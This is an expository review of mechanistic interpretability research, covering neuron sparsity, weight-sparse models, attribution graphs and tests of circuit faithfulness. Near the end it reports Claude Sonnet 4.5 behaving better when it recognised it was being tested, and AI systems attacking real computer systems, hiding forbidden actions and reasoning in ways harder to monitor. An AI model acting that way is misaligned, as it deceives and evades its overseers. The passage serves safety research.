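Reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, one researcher described it as the year's most important AI paper, while Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because knowing what each neuron does is only the start of knowing what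 they compute together. Potts, Nanda and Hilton commented before Goodfire published its companion study. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B carry out addition, both in sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In this case, the group may be a better node in the circuit than any single neuron in it.

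The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured sparsity in 23 open models. It kept only the strongest neurons on each token and counted how many each model needed to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also looked less sparse once inneratom-ai included a "shared expert" that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. By the same rule, the model then kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent.

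These numbers make it less likely that anyone could follow everything a large model does when it processes a token by reading its neurons. They matter less for a circuit, which only has to account for one behaviour. They also don't measure whether the neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 percent claim. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows how well these methods work on models with secret architectures.

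### Superposition between the neurons

The neurons could be mostly readable even if the superposition hypothesis is right about another part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs much more compression. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, and each neuron adds its output to the stream in a fixed direction. At most 4,096 of these directions can be at right angles to each other, so the outputs must overlap. Linsefors also expects that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

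This seems the most plausible position at the moment. If it is right, neurons are good nodes for the MLPs, but the edges between them may still be noisy, because a neuron that reads one signal from the residual stream also picks up a little of many others. It leaves open what the nodes should be inside attention heads, which have no such neurons.

### Models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a network to have simpler parts instead of looking for better parts in an existing one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A node in one of their circuits can be a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or one point where a component reads from or writes to the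 residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 or less, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a quotation has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects that a token is an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing quote the model predicts.

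Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the whole text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes it with only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the whole model. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, which suggests, but doesn't show, that they use a similar method.

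Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the level of the leading models. In harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, although one weight can take part in many circuits.

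The larger problem is that a readable circuit in a sparse model may not exist in the model people use. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

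### What evidence would decide?

Researchers could compare neurons and learned features more fairly by building circuits from both in the same model, on tasks harder than verb agreement. They should hold both kinds of circuit to the same standard of faithfulness and report how much each depends on error terms. If neuron circuits stayed as small as feature circuits, there would be little reason to accept the approximations of a sparse autoencoder.

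Settling the dispute about readability requires independent judges. They could describe a random sample of neurons and learned features without knowing which were which. Other people could then use the descriptions to predict activations, including weak ones, on passages chosen to be misleading. Repeating the procedure on random directions and on networks with random weights would show how often it produces convincing descriptions when there is no meaningful feature to describe.

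Superposition predicts, more specifically, that a network should contain a feature spread over neurons that mainly do other things, and a later neuron that recovers the feature from their combined activations. Several clear examples in MLP neurons would count strongly against Cammarata. A thorough search that found none would support him, if the same search could find such circuits in small networks built to contain them.

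Weight-sparse models need a different test because their parts are already fairly readable. A circuit found in a sparse model should let researchers predict which inputs will fool an ordinary model and which changes to that model's activations will alter its answer. The bracket and quotation circuits did this in a few simple cases.

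## How is a single answer traced through a model's features?

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers need a circuit for that prompt, made of parts they can interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe the best-known method for finding one. They train a second network whose features imitate the model's MLPs, then draw an attribution graph, which shows how those features affect each other and the output on a single prompt. They tried the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model from October 2024.

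### Replacing the MLPs

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe what the network represents at one point, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP, with only a few features active at once.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one:

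features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(*W*_enc × stream at layer ℓ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = the sum, over layers *k* from 1 to ℓ, of *W*_dec(*k* → ℓ) × features at layer *k*

JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, summed over all layers, and a penalty discourages using many features.

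Graphs are shorter when they are built with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers. In one example, the prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia, and the model has to name the match for Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could be wrong. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. If the real model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out that interaction.

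### A replacement model for one prompt

The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. When the researchers replaced the MLPs with it, the resulting "replacement model" matched the original's top prediction on 50 percent of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

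The replacement model goes wrong partly because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the errors build up. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model", which makes two corrections:

1. It adds back whatever the features missed. If one entry of an MLP's output is 5.0 on this prompt and the features supply 4.2, an error term supplies the other 0.8.
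2. It fixes the attention patterns, and the scaling in layer normalisation, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

The activations and logits now match the original model's exactly, but they do so by construction, which is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. They also match only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes in describing the same technique.

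Researchers fix the attention patterns for the same reason as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. When the patterns are constant, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph, and researchers can calculate each contribution separately.

### Calculating an edge

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

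*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the source's activation. The effective weight, *w*(*s* → *t*), is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. Routes that pass through another feature appear in the graph as separate edges.

For example, suppose a source feature responds to the word "Digital", and each unit of its activation adds (1, 2) to the stream at that word. A head at the last token puts 0.5 of its attention on "Digital" and copies the vector from there, so (0.5, 1) reaches the last token. The target feature, which promotes the letter D, multiplies the two numbers by 0.4 and 0.3 and adds the results. The effective weight is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the source has an activation of 4, the edge has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

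If the target also receives 1.5 from a feature for acronyms and −0.3 from an error term, its total input is 3.2. This is above its threshold of 1, so the target activates with a value of 3.2. The edges into the target therefore add up to its full activation, but the graph doesn't show what produces the error term, which has no incoming edges.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. In the example, 2, 1.5 and 0.3 become shares of about 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08. They then multiply the shares along each path to the output and add the results. If the D feature supplies half of the input to the final answer, the "Digital" feature's influence through that path is 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.26. A direct edge from "Digital"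 to the answer with a share of 0.1 would bring the feature's total influence to about 0.36.

Removing nodes and edges with little influence typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. Researchers choose how much to remove. On one prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and had a completeness of 0.70, meaning roughly that features in the graph supplied 70 percent of the input to the nodes that mattered. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and had a completeness of 0.87, and a stricter one kept 27 and had 0.58.

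The researchers label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph. They also group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts were active on it in one prompt. Only the fact that the word starts with D mattered for that prompt, so the researchers combined the three into one supernode.

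### Completing an invented acronym

That prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have seen the name followed by its acronym.

The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each of these words activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those features activate another that promotes "DAG" as a whole, and they also raise the logit for "DAG" directly. Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one. "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

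The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They reversed the activation of every feature in a supernode, so that a 4 became −4, and measured how the other supernodes and the output changed. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. The activation of the "DA" features fell when the researchers reversed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph.

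These tests are fairly coarse. The researchers changed whole groups of features, kept the attention patterns fixed, and for each group reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect on the answer. Some agreement with the graph is also automatic, because the researchers held the earlier layers at the altered values, and effects within those layers had to match the graph's direct edges. Changes in the model's output are better evidence, since this method doesn't guarantee them.

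### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have learned that "Austin" is a likely word after "capital" and "Dallas", with no intermediate step.

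In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that skipped the Texas features.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

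In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the prompt about Dallas with California features from a version about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so an association between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain the new answer, but a step that looks up the capital of whichever state is active can. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, though some needed stronger activations, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less well.

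### A rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model writes one token at a time, and the researchers expected to find that it looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Attention heads at every later position can use the line break's stream, so a word represented there can affect the whole line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features also promoted features for making a comparison, which suggests that the coming rhyme helped determine the words leading up to it.

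The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break, and had no effect at other tokens. They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. It usually rewrote the line to suit. A poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light" went on to describe a peaceful night, but with the "green" feature its second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." (One of the successes that the researchers print for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so they may have counted close substitutes.)

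This is strong evidence that a representation of a later word can shape the words before it, even though training only rewards the model for predicting the next token. It's less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for an upcoming rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may have found the rhyme some other way.

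### Adding 36 and 59

The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B was a collection of narrow rules. The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows similar rules and how they feed into each other.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to adding something near 36 to something near 60 and activate a feature for sums near 92. A separate path works out the last digit. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. As a simplified example, if the first path favours 88 to 97 and the second favours numbers ending in 5, only 95 gets support from both.

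Ameisen and colleagues call the features that combine two inputs, such as 6 and 9, "lookup table" features, and they explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A single feature that added separate contributions from the two numbers and became active above some threshold could not detect only sums of 5. It would have to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3. But the contributions from those two sums add up to the same total as the contributions from 1+3 and 2+4. If 1+4 and 2+3 are both above the threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

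The interventions mostly separated the two paths. Suppressing the features for a final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the explanation that the model replaces the missing digit with a copy of the other one, because 6+6 ends in 2. The paths seem real, but nobody could have predicted both answers from the graph.

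When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation had the same two paths as before, with no carrying. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain their sums, and it learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match its method.

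The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. In a list of academic citations, it was active when the model was about to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, 36 years after 1959, which counts as the journal's year zero. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is difficult to explain as recall of a familiar sequence, because the model uses the same feature to complete sums, citations and tables of astronomical measurements.

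### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

The method also fails completely on some prompts. When the model refused a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. The largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5 percent in the research model.

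A graph shows only active features, but sometimes it matters that a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model made something up, researchers would need to know what had turned off the features for being unable to answer. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", but they have no general way to pick out the relevant features from tens of millions of inactive ones.

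Features grouped under one label can have less in common than the label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. In a diagram, a box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts. This makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to the next.

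The transcoder's weights could in principle show which features are connected on every prompt, but many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together and so have no effect. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at features that are active on sums, and most of the connections between those features made sense. They also tried weighting each connection by how strongly its two features are active together. This removes much of the noise for other features, but it can hide real connections in which one feature reliably keeps another switched off.

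### Does the stand-in work like the model?

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data and still compute those outputs differently from the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared how the original model and its replacement respond to changes. They ablated one feature in the original model and measured the effect on another. Across many pairs, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the first feature's influence on the second in the graph. They also made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So the graphs predict effects a few layers away better than effects at the other end of the network.

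Better transcoders might reduce this problem, but the usual scores don't measure it directly. A graph's replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input to the output without passing through an error term. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a new design that scored 0.04 higher than a comparable one with the same number of active features. But a score can also be higher just because the graph is bigger. In the same comparison, the design with the worst reconstruction error of the four came second, which the paper attributes to its using 452 features per token instead of 360, giving the graph more routes that avoid errors.

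*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues for the stricter standard of how closely the whole replacement model's predictions match the original's. The replacement model should also respond to changes as the original does. The 50 percent figure comes from this kind of test, and by this standard the replacement model is still a rough approximation.

### Explaining where attention goes

The most serious gap in attribution graphs was that they didn't explain attention. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why a head attended to "Sally", which is the central step in an induction circuit. The 2021 methods explained this better.

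Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic filled part of the gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They use the fact that a head's attention score is a product of two vectors, one from each position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for every pair of features. Suppose two features are active at the current token and two at an earlier one, and the four terms are 3, 2, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 5.3, and two pairs account for nearly all of it. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they can tell which scores to examine.

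For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the heads combined a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. Earlier heads had moved the information about "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching first names with the titles that come before them. This mechanism resembles the induction circuit, but its heads match kinds of words as well as particular tokens, and it involves many more than two heads. The researchers had to change between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated.

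The method also helped explain how the model answers multiple-choice questions. For a question about the end of the Second World War, the original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the "B" in the prompt. The new analysis found attention heads that attend to features for a correct answer, and these features were active on "1945". Moving them to a different option changed the model's choice.

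Part of the explanation is still missing. How much a head attends to one position depends on the other positions, so a full account must also explain why the head didn't attend elsewhere. Researchers have to look for those reasons by hand. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. This keeps errors smaller, but effects that pass through MLPs are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

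Other researchers have sought simpler descriptions of why a head attends. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space where queries and keys interact into a few readable parts, and found that attention scores are high when query and key features align within one of those parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that each head attends to few positions. In ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90 percent of an average edge required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than before this training. As with weight-sparse models, the simpler circuit describes the altered model rather than the original.

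### Two laboratories change their aims

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues). The team now starts from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks with a clear result.

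One reason was that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. The team also thought it had been too easy to mistake activity for progress. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by reducing their reconstruction error, without knowing how small the error had to be or what reducing it further would make possible. Practical tests were more informative, and often disappointing. For instance, the researchers expected classifiers built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but these classifiers mostly didn't.

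The DeepMind team cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model for the new approach. Claude had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represents this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They could do this without tracing the circuit that produced the direction. The DeepMind team did not call for an end to more ambitious work, which it said might succeed with more time and investment.

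On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

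Lindsey cites the needs of current safety work as a reason. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable for catching such behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants tools that detect problems directly from a model's activations, including problems that never appear in its text.

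## What shows that a proposed circuit is right?

A search for a circuit nearly always returns something, so researchers need separate evidence that the model uses what they found. Correlation is the weakest evidence, because an attention head might be active whenever a prompt contains a repeated name even though no later component uses its output. Interventions give better evidence. Removing a part tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and removing everything else tests whether it is sufficient.

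Both tests have limits. A part can be necessary for a task without being very specific to it. For example, almost everything a model does depends on its first MLP. A sufficient circuit may also contain a lot that the task doesn't need, since the whole model is sufficient for every task it can perform.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria when they tested their circuit for indirect object identification. Let *F*(*C*) be the average lead of the right name over the wrong one when researchers keep the circuit *C* and ablate all other heads. *M* is the whole model, and *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit with a set of its parts, *K*, also ablated.

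- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small, so that the circuit performs like the model.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small for every *K*, so that the two still perform alike after the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every part *v* in the circuit, there should be some *K* for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large, so that each part makes a difference in at least some conditions.

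For the circuit of 26 heads, *F*(*M*) is 3.56 and *F*(*C*) is 3.10. The gap is 0.46, or 13 percent of the model's lead.

Faithfulness alone can be misleading. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, which left out the Negative and Backup Name Movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was the better circuit by this measure, but it did much worse on completeness. When the researchers removed a whole class of heads from both the model and the cruder circuit, the model kept far more of its lead.

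### When two paths give the same answer

Suppose a model has two separate paths, A and B, that can each find the right name. The right name leads by 4 if at least one path works and by 0 if neither does.

| Removed from the model | Lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| A and B | 0 |

Suppose a model has two paths, A and B, and either one alone produces the model's full score of 4. A researcher who removes one path at a time will conclude that neither matters. A circuit containing only A will be perfectly faithful, because its score matches the full model's (|4 − 4| = 0), even though it leaves out B.

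The completeness test reveals the mistake. If the circuit *C* contains only A, removing *K* = A leaves nothing of the circuit, so its lead is 0, while the model still has B and a lead of 4. The gap is |0 − 4| = 4. If the circuit contains both paths, removing A leaves both the circuit and the model with B, and the gap is 0.

The example also shows why the minimality formula needs *K*. Removing A from the circuit with both paths changes nothing, but if *K* = B, so that B is already gone, removing A reduces the lead from 4 to 0.

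Real models have this kind of redundancy too. When other parts compensate for missing ones, as the Backup Name Movers do, researchers call it self-repair or the hydra effect. In the example, both paths work all the time, whereas some of the backup heads copy the right name mainly when the Name Movers are missing. An ablation can therefore create a computation that the intact model hardly uses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors models that still work without them.

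A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers couldn't test completeness for every *K*. The gap between the circuit and the model stayed small when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when they built *K* one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain why their effect was so large. The circuit did better on minimality. Each head, given a suitable *K*, changed the lead by at least 1 percent of its original value.

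### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Researchers can correctly identify the parts of a circuit but be wrong about what those parts do. To test an explanation, they can use it to predict which activations can be swapped without changing the model's behavior.

For example, Wang and colleagues thought that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads record where a repeated name first occurred, rather than which name it is. If so, the heads' outputs from a prompt with a different repeated name in the same place should work just as well. As predicted, swapping in those outputs reduced the lead by less than 8 percent as much as corrupting the S-Inhibition Heads did. Outputs from prompts with the repeated name in a different place reduced it by at least 88 percent as much.

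Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to a whole explanation at once:

1. The researchers state which properties of the input each part responds to.
2. They replace each part's activation with its value on a random input that shares those properties.
3. They replace the activations of parts that supposedly don't matter with values from unrelated inputs.
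4. They measure how much of the model's performance survives.

A large drop means the explanation has left something out. Success is weaker evidence if the explanation is vague. For example, if every detail of the input matters under the explanation, only identical inputs count as equivalent, so the replacements change nothing.

In causal abstraction, researchers write the explanation as a small program and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They run the program and the network on two inputs, then copy a variable's value from the second run into the first in both. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps for which the program and the network give the same answer.

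Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they replaced Texas features with California features. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento", as would the answer of a program that finds the state and then looks up its capital.

Swaps can also detect redundancy that ablation misses. Méloux and colleagues use a version of the two-path example in which the input is 0 or 1, A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If researchers set either A or B to 0, the other still gives the right output for both inputs. But if the input is 0 and they set A to 1, the model outputs 1, while an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Only the explanation with both A and B correctly predicts the output for every such swap. In this example the researchers already knew which parts to swap, but in a large network they would have to find them first.

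High accuracy still doesn't prove an explanation right, because an incompatible explanation may score just as well, as Méloux and colleagues point out. Researchers can also get a high score for a program the network doesn't implement if they allow a very flexible match between the program's variables and the network's activations. Other researchers have proved that existing causal abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks.

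### Statistical tests of six circuits

How small does a gap have to be, and how important does an edge have to be? *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* answers such questions with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the model on about half of the examples, with anything from 40 to 60 percent counting as equal.
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's performance.
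- **Minimality:** the researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the new edges. They repeat this many times. The circuit fails if there is good evidence that one of its own edges doesn't outperform 90 percent of the random ones.

Only the hard-coded circuits passed all three.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
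| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. The researchers could also remove about 20 percent of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and about 50 percent from the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

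This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit matters, because the two tests of minimality differ. Wang and colleagues could remove other heads first, to reveal the effect of a head that had a substitute. The statistical test removes one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so a circuit containing both A and B from the two-path example would fail it, even though the model uses both paths.

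Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers didn't detect a difference. Using fewer examples would make both tests easier to pass, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* gives no estimate of how often the tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of differences, so a circuit could pass if it scored far too high on half the examples and far too low on the other half.

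The discovered circuits did much better on the looser tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. This comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size can still be missing an edge that the task needs. But the result does make it very unlikely that the discovered circuits are faithful by chance.

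### Four grades of minimality

Even a circuit in which every part matters may not be the smallest one that works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example is a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

- *a* outputs *x*₂.
- *b* and *c* both output *x*₁.
- *d* and *e* both output 1 if the two inputs differ, and otherwise 0.
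- *f* always outputs 0.

The network's final output is 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Since *b* and *c* cancel out, as do *d* and *e*, the final output always equals *x*₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs *x*₂ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | *a*, *f* |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | *a*, *b*, *c* |
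| Subset-minimal | Removing any one part or group of parts breaks it | *b*, *d* |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | *a* |

The circuit with *a*, *b* and *c* would pass any test that removed one part at a time. Without *b*, for instance, nothing cancels *c*. But removing *b* and *c* together leaves *a*, which works on its own. Neither part of the circuit with *b* and *d* can be removed, but that circuit is still twice as big as it needs to be.

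A search that goes through the parts once and removes whatever it can, as ACDC does with edges, may stop at one of the weaker grades of minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't guarantee that condition. In GPT-2 small, the cruder circuit of 13 heads had a gap of 0.1, and adding the other 13 heads increased the gap to 0.46. If researchers required a gap below 0.2, the smaller circuit would pass and the larger one would fail.

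Finding the smallest circuit is harder. Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of parts whose removal breaks the model. Under the same condition, every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each group, so it can be no smaller than the smallest set of parts that meets this requirement. If that set is faithful, no faithful circuit is smaller.

### Proving that a circuit matches

Most tests of faithfulness use a sample of inputs, so the circuit could fail on an input that is only slightly different. Hadad and colleagues instead require that

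|model's output − circuit's output| ≤ δ

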